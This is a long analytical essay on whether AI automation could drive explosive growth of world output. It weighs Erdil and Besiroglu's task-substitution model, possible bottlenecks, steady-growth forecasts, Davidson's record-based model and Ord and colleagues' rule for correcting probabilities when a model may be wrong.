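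How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Erdil and Besiroglu measure the effect with a simple model in which output combines a large number of equally important tasks. Suppose machines can do all but a fraction f of them, at almost no cost. People and other resources then move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much input as before. Output rises by a factor of

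f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold. If f is 0.25 and ρ is −2, the exponent is −1.5 and output rises 8-fold. The table shows other combinations, including the ends of the 0.45 to 0.87 range that Knoblach and colleagues found for the United States.

| Tasks left to people (f) | σ = 0.33 (ρ = −2) | σ = 0.45 | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.87 |
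|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 210 |
| 25% | 8 | 12 | 16 | 43,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 66 | 100 | 49 million |
| 5% | 89 | 230 | 400 | 10 billion |

The last column shows the danger of taking the formula literally. The formula assumes that machines supply unlimited amounts of every automated task. If they supplied only nine times as much of each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation.

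The measured elasticity also differs slightly from the one in the formula. Knoblach and colleagues studied how easily capital replaces labour across the present economy, whereas the formula depends on how well one task's output replaces another's after machines have taken over most tasks, which nobody has observed. A lower elasticity would reduce the gains but not eliminate them. Even with σ at zero, automating 90% of tasks would raise output tenfold, because ten times as many people and resources would be available for the remaining tasks.

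That depends on people and resources being able to move between tasks. If they couldn't, the exponent would be 1/ρ, and the gains of 100-fold and 8-fold would shrink to 10-fold and 2-fold. In an exchange with Davidson, Benjamin Jones wrote that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold increase with ρ at −0.5, which is the result without movement. With movement, the increase would be eightfold. Jones did not state his elasticity, but without movement a gain of 50% requires σ to be about 0.37, which is below the measured range. With movement, automating half of all tasks always at least doubles output in this model.

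#### From a large gain to fast growth

A large gain produces explosive growth only if it arrives quickly. At an average growth rate of 30% a year, a 100-fold increase takes 17.6 years and an 8-fold increase takes about 8. Erdil and Besiroglu think that automation could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. A 100-fold gain spread evenly over 35 years would mean growth of 14% a year.

They reply that the growth would not be even. When tasks depend on one another, automating the early ones achieves little because the others still hold back output, and the last few bring enormous gains. We can see this by setting ρ to −1 and letting machines take over 1% of all tasks each year:

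| Tasks left to people | Years taken | Rise in output | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 50% | 50 | 4-fold | 2.8% |
| From 50% to 10% | 40 | 25-fold | 8.4% |
| From 10% to 5% | 5 | 4-fold | 32% |

In this example, annual growth passes 30% only when about 8% of tasks remain to be automated. If automation stopped with 10% of tasks left, the economy would still become 100 times larger, but growth would never exceed about 21% a year. The share of tasks never automated can therefore determine whether growth becomes explosive, even when the total gain is huge.

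The same arithmetic weakens the argument from computers. If computers automated 10% of all tasks over 40 years, the formula with ρ at −1 gives a total gain of 23%, or about 0.5% a year. We would therefore expect modest growth during the digital era whether or not nearly complete automation would cause an explosion.

#### Which tasks might remain

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good information about f. They regard 5% to 10% as realistic for tasks that people value only when other people do them. Chess is an example, since spectators still pay to watch human champions even though computers play better. But they also allow that people might need to supervise unreliable AI systems or keep important decisions for themselves, which would make 25% less implausible than it looks.

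Hammond thinks demand for human work would grow as people got richer. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns several times the average wage in India because her customers can afford to pay for a human. He also doubts that people could consume so much more, since even someone who owns hundreds of cars has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows for spending to shift towards human services, and it still gives an 8-fold gain with f at 25% and σ at one-third. But it doesn't allow for a limit on how much anyone wants in total. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that energy use, chip production or military strength might still grow explosively if measured output did not. Such growth may matter more for some purposes, but it would not be explosive growth of GWP.

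Some tasks may be hard to improve even if machines can do them. Benjamin Jones points out that self-driving cars would replace drivers without getting anyone across town faster, and more cars might only add to the traffic. Faster travel requires an invention, and research can be slow too. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for someone to build it. Davidson replied that a growing population of AI systems could keep moving to whatever work people still valued, such as controlling construction robots or finding ways to extend life. That would overcome a shortage of labour or ideas, but it would not necessarily speed up a process that takes a fixed amount of time.

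### The chance of a bottleneck nobody has listed

Going through known obstacles can't settle how likely an unknown one is. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore make a rough estimate from history. They count a rise of 1.5 orders of magnitude in the growth rate since farming began, which is about thirtyfold, or from 0.1% to 3%. Over that stretch they count one new bottleneck, the failure of population to keep up with output. Explosive growth would require one more order of magnitude. They then apply a version of Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before:

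chance of a new bottleneck = 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

If a process produced one bottleneck over 1.5 orders of magnitude, its chance of producing none over the next order of magnitude is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. With n bottlenecks over the same past range, the chance would be 0.6 to the power n. The table varies both the number of bottlenecks and the size of the past acceleration.

| Bottlenecks counted | Growth rose 10-fold | 30-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
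|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 70% | 58% |

The thousandfold column is plausible, since Roodman's figures show a rise that large between the earliest interval and the fastest. It also isn't clear that one is the right number of bottlenecks to count. The dependence on plants for energy before coal might qualify, and so might the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With a count of zero, the formula gives a 0% chance of any future bottleneck, which isn't credible. The estimate is best taken to mean only that a future bottleneck is neither very unlikely nor almost certain.

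It also assumes that bottlenecks appear at a steady rate as growth accelerates, and that the next one would keep growth below 30%. Both assumptions could be wrong in either direction. An automated economy might overcome obstacles that stopped a human one, or might meet several that never mattered at 3% growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that fixed inputs block explosive growth substantially below 40%, without giving a figure. One reason is that the obvious physical limits are far away. They estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a 70-fold expansion. Output could therefore grow by close to two orders of magnitude without any improvement in efficiency. A 70-fold increase would take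 about 16 years at 30% annual growth.

However, these figures measure how much land and energy exist, not how quickly people or machines could use them. If efficiency didn't improve, 30% growth would require 30% more power every year, along with the mines, factories and transmission lines to deliver it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that only very long delays in investment would prevent explosive growth.

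Their other reasons are that labour and capital together seem to have returns to scale well above the 0.68 threshold, and that a switch from human to AI workers could cause a temporary surge even if a bottleneck later stopped it. These are good reasons to doubt that land, energy or capital would be the obstacle, but weaker reasons to doubt that there is a bottleneck nobody has thought of. Von Foerster and colleagues, for instance, did not foresee that richer parents would choose to have fewer children.

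Erdil and Besiroglu consider eight other objections, including regulation, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. Many small risks can still add up to a large one. If nine objections each had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one would do so is 61% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all succeeded or failed together.

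Erdil and Besiroglu expect the truth to lie between these extremes, because the objections have common causes. If large numbers of AI systems prove very good at solving problems in general, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. If the elasticity of substitution is much lower than present estimates, human supervision, a preference for human services and restrictions on AI in particular jobs would all become more serious obstacles.

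## Why the same doubt applies to forecasts of steady growth

Someone who sets the growth models aside because nobody has tested them under full automation still needs a forecast, and usually expects the world economy to grow at about today's rate or a little below it. More than a century of good data supports that forecast, but all of it comes from economies that depended on human workers, and investment could not increase their number.

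Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in the semi-endogenous model, human reproduction limits growth, and that this limit would disappear if firms could build workers. Growth might still stay near 3%, because of a bottleneck or because the model is wrong, but we can't conclude from the modern record that it would.

Anyone who doubts that full automation will arrive this century has to extrapolate less. But even without full automation, steady growth depends on some conditions that may not last.

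### How economists forecast growth to 2100

Davidson briefly reviewed forecasts of world output to 2100 and found three methods.

| Method | Data | Forecast growth in income per person | Room left for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend statistics | Since 1900 | About 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1 point | More than 25 standard deviations above the average |
| Growth models | After 1900, often only after 1950 | 1% to 3% a year | None in most models |
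| Survey of experts | Respondents saw figures for 1900 to 2000 | 2.06% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points | Below 10%, and probably below 1% |

The statistical forecasts assume that

growth in a given year = μ + temporary deviation

where μ is a constant and the deviations average out to zero. Growth can drift away from μ for a while but has to return. Davidson points out that this equation would give a constant long-run rate even if someone fitted it to a record that plainly accelerated. If the deviations followed a bell curve, 25 standard deviations would mean a probability below 10^−137. That is about as extreme as the chance of no explosion in some of Roodman's fits, and it deserves as little trust, because neither figure allows for the equation being wrong.

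Most of the growth models take the future number of workers from United Nations projections and assume that technology improves at its recent average rate. In one model that Davidson describes, technology improves faster as more people go to university, but the model still predicts only a moderate rise because its data also begin after 1900.

Christensen and colleagues' 2018 survey is harder to dismiss, since experts can allow for a break in the trend. Davidson considers it the best evidence among these forecasts against explosive growth. No respondent gave a 90th percentile above 6% a year. But the researchers did not ask about explosive growth or show respondents the longer record, and the respondents rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

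The surveyed experts also forecast average growth up to 2100, which a short surge would barely affect. We calculate that 77 years of 2% growth and three years of 30% growth average 2.9% a year, which is within the experts' combined 10th-to-90th percentile range of 0.6% to 3.5%. With ten years of 30% growth over the same 80 years, the average is 5.1%. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against decades of explosive growth than against a few years of it.

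Constant-rate forecasts have also done badly over long periods. In the next table, we take the average growth rate of each interval in Roodman's series and project it forward, as a forecaster at the end of that interval might have done.

| Forecast made in | Growth rate projected | Year forecast | Forecast GWP ($ trillions) | Actual GWP ($ trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.31% | 1913 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
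| 1870 | 0.84% | 1970 | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 1913 | 2.1% | 2019 | 25 | 74 |
| 1950 | 1.8% | 2019 | 18 | 74 |
| 1970 | 4.9% | 2019 | 141 | 74 |

The first four forecasts are too low by factors of roughly three to five, and the last is too high by a factor of almost two. Assuming constant growth has worked much better for US output per person, where the hypothetical economist of 1929 would have missed the 1987 level by only 5%. But forecasts of explosive growth are about GWP, which also depends on population and on how quickly poorer countries catch up.

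### Where the constant rate comes from

The standard neoclassical growth model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, produces steady growth only because economists usually assume that technology improves at a constant rate. It therefore doesn't provide a separate theoretical reason to expect steady growth. Investment alone can't sustain growth in this model, so the long-run rate depends on how fast technology improves. If technology improves at 1% a year and labour receives two-thirds of income, output per person grows at 1.5% a year. If technology improves at 2% a year instead, output per person grows at 3%, and if the rate of improvement rises over time, growth rises too.

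Econ-ARK's *Generic Analysis of Endogenous Growth Models*, a set of university lecture notes, says that "growth is caused mostly by a factor that is not in the model". The notes explain that Solow and others left technology outside their models for convenience. They wanted to assume perfect competition, the simplest account of how firms behave, and perfect competition requires constant returns to scale. Roodman uses the same production rule and gets accelerating growth once investment also improves technology.

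This assumption is convenient, and for the past century it has also been roughly true of the richest countries, but it fails over the longer record. Kremer (1993) noted that population grew much faster than exponentially, which is inconsistent with technology improving at a constant rate if technology limited population. The model can't explain changes within the modern period either. According to a Reed College coursebook (2019), this began to trouble economists in the 1980s, when they realised that US productivity growth had slowed from about 1974.

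Davidson finds that later theorists had surprising difficulty deriving the constant rate. New technology makes further research easier by providing better tools, but it also uses up the easiest discoveries. Growth in technology is constant only if these two effects cancel exactly, and Solow wrote of one such model that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect that kind of luck. Growth accelerates without limit if the first effect is slightly stronger, and fades if the second is.

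Pietro Peretto proposed a solution in 2020. In his model, growth attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and so keep the growth rate steady. But the model assumes that a firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to its technology. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be constant if these costs rose with technology to the power of 0.9 instead.

Whatever kept US growth steady for more than a century may continue to do so, even if economists can't identify it. Davidson gives about a 25% chance that output per person in the leading economies will keep growing by around 2% a year until 2100. But without a good explanation for steady growth, a forecast that it will continue rests almost entirely on the modern record, with little independent support from forecasters' models.

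### Growth with a shrinking population

The semi-endogenous model explains steady growth only while the number of researchers keeps growing. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) asks what happens if that number shrinks. In the United Nations figures from 2019 that he uses, women had an average of 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, too few to keep a population constant. Ideas cross borders, so growth depends on the combined population of all the countries that produce them.

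Jones keeps the earlier research equation but lets everyone contribute ideas, so the whole population takes the place of the researchers. Output per person rises in proportion to technology. If population falls by a constant percentage each year, fewer people look for ideas that are also getting harder to find. Income per person then approaches a ceiling:

final income / present income = (1 + φ × g / (λ × d))^(1/φ)

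Here λ and φ are the same constants as in the research equation, g is the present growth rate of income per person, and d is the rate at which population falls. If g and d are both 1% a year, λ is 1 and φ is 3, the result is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, so people would end up only about 60% richer than today, however long they waited. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 2, which also fit the US evidence, they would end up about 90% richer. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, and λ were 1, incomes would stop at about 2.7 times their present level.

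If population merely stops growing, there is no ceiling, but growth still slows. We used Jones's equations with the first set of values to compare the two cases.

| Years from now | Constant population: growth in income per person and in GWP | Population falling 1% a year: growth in income per person | Population falling 1% a year: growth in GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.57% | 0.47% | −0.5% |
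| 50 | 0.40% | 0.28% | −0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.13% | −0.9% |

After a century of decline, GWP would be about half its present size, although each person would be 43% richer.

The growth models in Davidson's review miss most of this effect. When the United Nations projects a smaller population, the models reduce the number of workers but let technology improve as fast as before, which ignores the ideas the missing people would have had.

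Jones is extrapolating too, because the estimates of λ and φ come from decades when the number of researchers was growing rapidly. No one has yet observed what happens to research in a modern economy when the world's population falls for generations. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a semi-endogenous model in which output can outpace a declining population if research is productive enough. Others have suggested that fewer people would each have more capital to work with. Jones replies that this raises income indefinitely only if population falls faster than capital wears out. Population is unlikely to fall by much more than 1% a year, while capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year.

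Population decline is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay at 3%, but it makes slower growth more likely, which would still fit a steady-growth forecast in the broad sense. It doesn't make explosive growth more likely unless machines can replace the missing workers.

### Davidson's argument from ignorance

Davidson's case against ruling out explosive growth doesn't require any growth model to be right. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson (2021) observes that growth has become perhaps 100 times faster over human history. If we don't know why, we can't be confident that it won't speed up again. About 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is some evidence that the acceleration has ended, but it isn't decisive, because growth also seems to have slowed for the first thousand years CE and later reached new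 highs.

Davidson argues that to be confident of steady growth, one has to reject every theory on which explosive growth is plausible. Merely distrusting all growth theories doesn't justify that. People in 1600 could not have imagined the factories and machines that later raised growth, so being unable to imagine what would cause explosive growth isn't enough reason to rule it out.

Davidson also built a simple forecasting model that uses only the growth record. It divides history into periods in which GWP rose by a factor of 1.6 and measures how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project growth, it repeatedly multiplies today's rate by one of these past changes, drawn at random. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time GWP doubled. At that pace, by our calculation, growth of 3.5% would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 65 years. The model's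 median date for explosive growth is 2082, but it gives a 10% chance that explosive growth comes before 2035 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2870 or never.

Someone with no theory of growth could reasonably start from a forecast like this. How much of the forecast they should keep depends on whether the distant past is a fair guide to this century.

#### Whether recent data should count for more

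Recent figures are far more accurate than ancient ones, and they come from economies more like ours. Davidson's precedent for a pause that ended is also weak, because it depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. If the true figure was about a fifth lower, well within the margin of error, growth was about as slow in the five thousand years before that date as in the thousand years after it, so there was no pause. The present pause is also much longer, measured by how much economies grew during it. By Davidson's figures, GWP rose only 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, whereas output in the leading economies has risen 10- to 15-fold since about 1900 without growth accelerating.

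Davidson tested how much this matters by giving older observations less weight. In the table, the discount is the factor that reduces an observation's weight each time GWP halves going back in time.

| Discount | Weight of 1940 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay to the median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 23% | 10 years |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 21 years |
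| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 46 years |

Davidson prefers a discount of 0.9, which moves the median date to about 2093. A discount of 0.8 would move it well past 2100, but Davidson thinks it unreasonable to rely so heavily on the last 50 years for such a long forecast. Leaving out old data altogether has a similar effect. The forecast that explosive growth will probably come by 2100 holds if the data begin in 1300 but not if they begin in 1600.

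How much to discount older growth data depends on whether people or machines do most of the work. While people do, data from before the demographic transition should count for very little, because more output no longer leads to more people. If machines took over, that data might become more relevant than data from the twentieth century. Davidson concedes in a footnote that a discount of 0.9 may be an unhappy compromise for this reason.

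The objection therefore removes most of the argument's support for an acceleration that simply happens as the economy grows. It is much weaker against explosive growth under full automation, because the better data come from a period when investment could not produce workers. More accurate data from that period would not show what happens when investment can.

#### Electricity and computers

Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between about 1880 and 1950, and computers later took over work once done by rooms full of clerks. Both technologies changed daily life and scientific research, yet US income per person has grown at about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration. Philippon links a jump in US productivity in the 1930s to electricity, but even that jump didn't lead to ever-faster growth.

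In the semi-endogenous model, inventions like electric motors and computers can sustain growth and make people much richer without raising the long-run growth rate, because they do not make labour an accumulable input. A firm that used them could produce more with each worker, but it still had to hire additional workers from a population that investment could not enlarge.

The coal and steam of the industrial revolution fit this account. They arrived before the demographic transition, when higher output could still lead to a larger population, and growth did accelerate. But that is one case, and new institutions or cheap energy could explain it as well. Economists also built the model already knowing that electricity and computers had not raised the growth rate. The account therefore shows that the twentieth century is consistent with explosive growth under full automation, but it provides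 no new evidence for such growth.

The objection does rule out the inference that AI will make growth explosive because it is as important as electricity. Davidson agrees that there is no particular reason to expect growth to change if AI only continues automation at its past pace. If machines take over many tasks but people remain essential, the experience of electricity and computers is a good reason to forecast steady growth.

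#### Stagnation and collapse

Ignorance about what drives growth is also a reason to take much slower growth seriously. Davidson agrees, and gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be growing by only about 1.4% a year, doubling roughly every 50 years. Growth could also reverse, and a forecaster who appeals to ignorance can't treat past accelerations as precedents while ignoring past declines. Jones recalls Kremer's account of Tasmania, where an isolated population lost technology over thousands of years, and of nearby Flinders Island, where everyone eventually died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, and a large, connected population is certainly less likely to lose technology.

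We can make a rough estimate with the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu used for bottlenecks. If we count the end of acceleration around 1900 as one break in the trend, and none in the 126 years since, the chance of another break in the 74 years to 2100 is

1 − 126/(126 + 74) = 37%

The 37% chance of a break is too high to ignore, but it covers every kind of break: a slide into stagnation, a collapse, a rise in growth from 3% to 5%, and a rise to 30%. Only the last would be explosive growth. The formula can't give a separate probability for each. To estimate those, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one kind of break over another, such as falling birth rates for stagnation or cheap machine workers for explosive growth.

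## How doubt about a model should change a probability

A growth model can supply such a reason, along with a probability of explosive growth. That probability holds only if the model is sound, and no model can fully allow for the chance that it is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to correct for this. They were writing about scientific reports that give tiny probabilities to catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, but their rule works for any forecast:

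probability = (trust × model's estimate) + (distrust × fallback estimate)

Trust is the probability that the model is sound, and distrust is 1 minus trust. The fallback estimate is the probability we would give the outcome without the model.

In one of their examples, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

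### What doubt does to a high forecast and a low one

The table applies the rule to two forecasts of explosive growth by 2100, using a fallback estimate of 10% for both. Both forecasts assume that full automation arrives. One model gives a probability of 90%, while a steady-growth model in which automation makes no difference gives 0.1%. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Trust in the model | Result if the model gives 90% | Result if the model gives 0.1% |
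|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 7% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

With trust at 0.6, the high forecast becomes 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. The low one becomes 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 4%, which is 40 times the model's figure. Doubt moves every forecast towards the fallback estimate, so it lowers forecasts above the fallback and raises those below it. Ord and colleagues make the same point. Doubt raises the risk in their cases only because they chose arguments that give extremely low probabilities, and it would lower an extremely high probability.

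The two results also depend on different inputs. Of the 58%, 54 points come from the model, so cutting the fallback from 10% to 1% only lowers the result to 54%. But almost all of the 4% comes from the fallback, so that result would be about 0.5% with a fallback of 1% and 12% with a fallback of 30%. Someone who thinks explosive growth is extremely unlikely therefore needs a reason for a very low fallback as well as a good steady-growth model.

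The model's estimate and the fallback must also refer to the same event under the same condition. The 58% assumes full automation, so it isn't the probability of explosive growth this century. If full automation had a 50% chance of arriving in time, that probability would be 29%, plus a little for explosive growth from some other cause.

### How much trust a model deserves

Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand, rather than whether it is correct. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for describing electrons in an atom. Similarly, a growth model could deserve a lot of trust when it predicts that automation will speed up growth, but much less when it predicts growth of 30% a year.

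The economist Matt Clancy takes roughly this position in *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate with Besiroglu about what would follow from AI that could do most or all human tasks. Clancy accepts that growth models point to faster growth if such AI existed, but he would not take them much further. He argues that economists make simplifications that are harmless in the setting a model was designed for, and that the risk of one of them mattering grows as the model is taken further from that setting.

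To estimate trust, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts:

trust = chance the theory is adequate × chance the model is adequate if the theory is × chance the calculation is correct

For explosive growth, the theory might be that growth comes from ideas and accumulable inputs. The model is one set of equations that applies the theory and leaves some things out, and the calculation turns the equations into a number. If we gave the theory, the model and the calculation 80%, 80% and 95% chances of being right, trust would be 61%, even though we were fairly confident at every step.

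Each part can fail separately. The designers of Castle Bravo, a nuclear bomb the United States tested in 1954, understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. In both cases the true value was higher than the prediction, so a model that omits something doesn't always predict too much.

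Calculations can also be fragile. Correcting the cost of an AI worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's example nearly halved the predicted growth.

### Where a fallback estimate can come from

Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest part of the rule to estimate. The fallback can't come from the model in doubt or from another model that shares its doubtful assumptions.

The growth record is one possible source for a starting probability, and Davidson's argument from ignorance is based on it. Besiroglu uses it in the debate to rule out very low starting probabilities, since growth has already accelerated greatly with farming and with industry. Clancy agrees that this gives explosive growth some chance, but points out that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden increase in the amount of intelligence in the economy.

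The record of individual technologies gives a much lower fallback. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that a typical new technology is very unlikely to cause explosive growth, and they would not expect it even from cheap nuclear fusion. They think AI is an exception because growth models predict such a large effect if labour can be accumulated. That is a reasonable argument for trusting the models, but we can't use it to choose a fallback, which applies when we have set those models aside.

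Expert opinion has a similar problem if the experts themselves rely on growth models. Davidson's estimate of a 2% chance of explosive growth without advanced AI isn't a fallback from such models, because Davidson chose such a low figure largely on the basis of growth theories in which only a faster-growing supply of minds can restart the acceleration. Davidson also thought that 5% to 10% could be reasonable.

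These sources give different numbers, and we know of no neutral way to choose between the two historical records. Ord and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the safety of particle colliders, so they asked what values a conclusion would require, and we can do the same here. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of explosive growth under full automation. If someone puts the probability below 5%, their trust in the model has to be below 0.056 even with a fallback of zero, because 0.056 × 90% is already 5%. If someone puts it above 80%, with a fallback of 10%, their trust has to be above 0.875. Both positions require an extreme view of the model, while probabilities between about 20% and 70% are compatible with a wide range of views.

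Strictly speaking, the fallback in Ord and colleagues' rule is the probability of the outcome if the model is wrong, and that probability can depend on why the model is wrong. If only the research equation fails, cheap AI workers could still cause explosive growth. If AI workers turn out to be much less useful than expected, explosive growth becomes very unlikely.

Clancy's final argument makes that second kind of failure seem more likely. He suspects that reasoning is too weak a tool to forecast a world so different from ours. If he is right, machines that reason very well may also change the world less than people expect, so anyone who distrusts the models for this reason should choose a lower fallback probability than the growth record suggests. The argument has some force against expecting great things from superhuman intelligence, but less against Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model,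 which only requires AI workers to be as productive as ordinary people and cheap to copy.

### Applying the rule to Roodman's near-certainty

In Roodman's preferred fit, the probability that the economy never explodes is 10^−69. That figure has almost no effect on the overall probability once we allow even a little doubt about the equation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the equation is right, and a 90% chance of no explosion if it is wrong. The overall chance of no explosion is then about 1% × 90%, or 0.9%. It would still be about 0.9% if the model's figure were 10^−43 or one in a million.

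To apply the model to this century, we also need to know when it predicts explosive growth. Davidson calculates that its median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with a 90% chance by 2065, so explosive growth by 2100 is close to certain under the model. With a fallback probability of 10%, a trust of 0.6 in the model gives a 64% chance of explosive growth by 2100, and a trust of 0.1 gives 19%.

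Lower trust in the equation is easier to defend for an economy that still depends on human workers, because the equation leaves out the demographic transition. It deserves more trust under full automation, where more output would again lead to more labour, but the evidence for its constants still comes from a very different economy.

The same rule applies to the statistical forecasts of steady growth, which put explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the average. If we distrust these forecasts even a little, the probability of explosive growth depends almost entirely on the fallback.

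### Objections that share a cause

A forecaster can also look at the separate reasons a model might fail. The usual mistake is then to treat them as independent. The chance that none of several objections blocks explosive growth is

chance the first fails × chance the second fails if the first did × chance the third fails if the first two did × …

If the objections are independent, the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next fails, so we can multiply their separate chances of failing. That is how nine objections, each with a 10% chance of being right, gave a combined 61% chance that at least one is right.

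Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections share causes, above all how good large numbers of AI systems prove to be at solving problems. If so, the 61% is too high. If these systems achieved less than expected, several objections would become stronger at once. Companies would have less reason to invest in automation, so it would take longer. Governments would give up less by restricting AI, so regulation would be easier to maintain. There might also be less urgency about making AI reliable.

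Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to be very capable or less capable, and that each of the nine objections has a 2% chance of succeeding in the first case and an 18% chance in the second, so that the average is still 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 17% if AI is very capable and 83% if it is less capable, which averages 50% instead of 61%. If we then learn that eight of the objections have failed, AI is probably very capable, and the chance that the ninth succeeds falls from 10% to 5%.

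Davidson's estimate shows how much this can matter. Davidson gives an 80% chance that AI robots able to replace any worker would tend to cause explosive growth. To reach that figure, Davidson starts with 80% confidence in theories in which ideas drive growth, raises it to 90% because other theories also predict an explosion, and lowers it back to 80% because the models may fail in such a new situation. Davidson then allows a 25% chance of an unexpected bottleneck, which lowers the estimate to 60% (0.8 × 0.75). But an unexpected bottleneck is one of the ways the models could fail. If the two risks overlapped completely, the result would be 75%, about what Davidson would have chosen without splitting the question up.

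Arguments for explosive growth can also depend on the same assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu offer three: automation restores the feedback from output to ideas, AI workers multiply quickly, and rapid automation produces a temporary surge. If each had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 88%. But all three require machines that can replace people cheaply, so they could fail together. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that if the first two failed, they might not give the third much weight either.

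Clancy is less worried about any single obstacle than about many small ones accumulating. Materials might hold back one industry, regulation another and slow experiments a third. The formula for blocking objections doesn't fit this worry well, because each obstacle could slow growth slightly without stopping it. But he also uses the idea of a common cause. Some replies to his concerns about regulation assume AI will be enormously valuable, so they become weaker if other obstacles make it less valuable.

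### The published probabilities

The published estimates are easy to misread because they use different conditions and definitions. The last row is a forecast of growth, not a probability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others about US growth if AI progress is rapid, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

| Source | Date | Estimate | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
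| Davidson, main conclusion | June 2021 | Above 10% | By 2100 | None |
| Davidson, detailed estimate | June 2021 | About 30% | Starts before 2100 | None |
| Davidson, detailed estimate | June 2021 | About 60% | Starts before 2100 | AI with an effect like that of AI robots arrives in time |
| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | June 2023 | 65% | Not stated | AI can do most or all tasks |
| Clancy, in Clancy and Besiroglu | June 2023 | 10% to 20% | Not stated | AI can do most or all tasks |
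| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2024 | About even; below 20% is unreasonably low | By 2100 | AI can do most or all tasks |
| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | US growth of 3.5% a year | 2050 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |

Davidson's 30% is the overall probability of explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Davidson put the chance of getting the necessary AI by 2080 at 45% and the chance of explosive growth if it arrives at 60%, which gives 27%. The 2% chance of explosive growth if it doesn't arrive adds about one point, and Davidson rounds the total to 30%. The misreading halves the conditional estimate and makes Davidson look more doubtful about the effects of automation than Erdil and Besiroglu, when Davidson was slightly more confident.

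Davidson defends "above 10%" as a robust minimum. It combines a chance of more than 30% that the AI arrives with a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. The 30% is a best guess, and Davidson wrote that on another day it might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is ambiguous. In their discussion, they give about even odds of explosive growth if AI can do nearly everything, but in their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The two probabilities can be close only if such AI is very likely. If it had an 80% chance of arriving, even odds of explosive growth afterwards would mean a 40% chance of both.

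The definitions of explosive growth also differ. Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year of 30% growth above the previous peak. Davidson's detailed estimate is for more than ten years of 30% growth in output per person. In the debate, explosive growth meant at least ten years at ten times the average growth rate of the past century, which Clancy took to be about 20% a year per person. A short surge would count under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition but not under the others, so the same probability would mean different things under different definitions.

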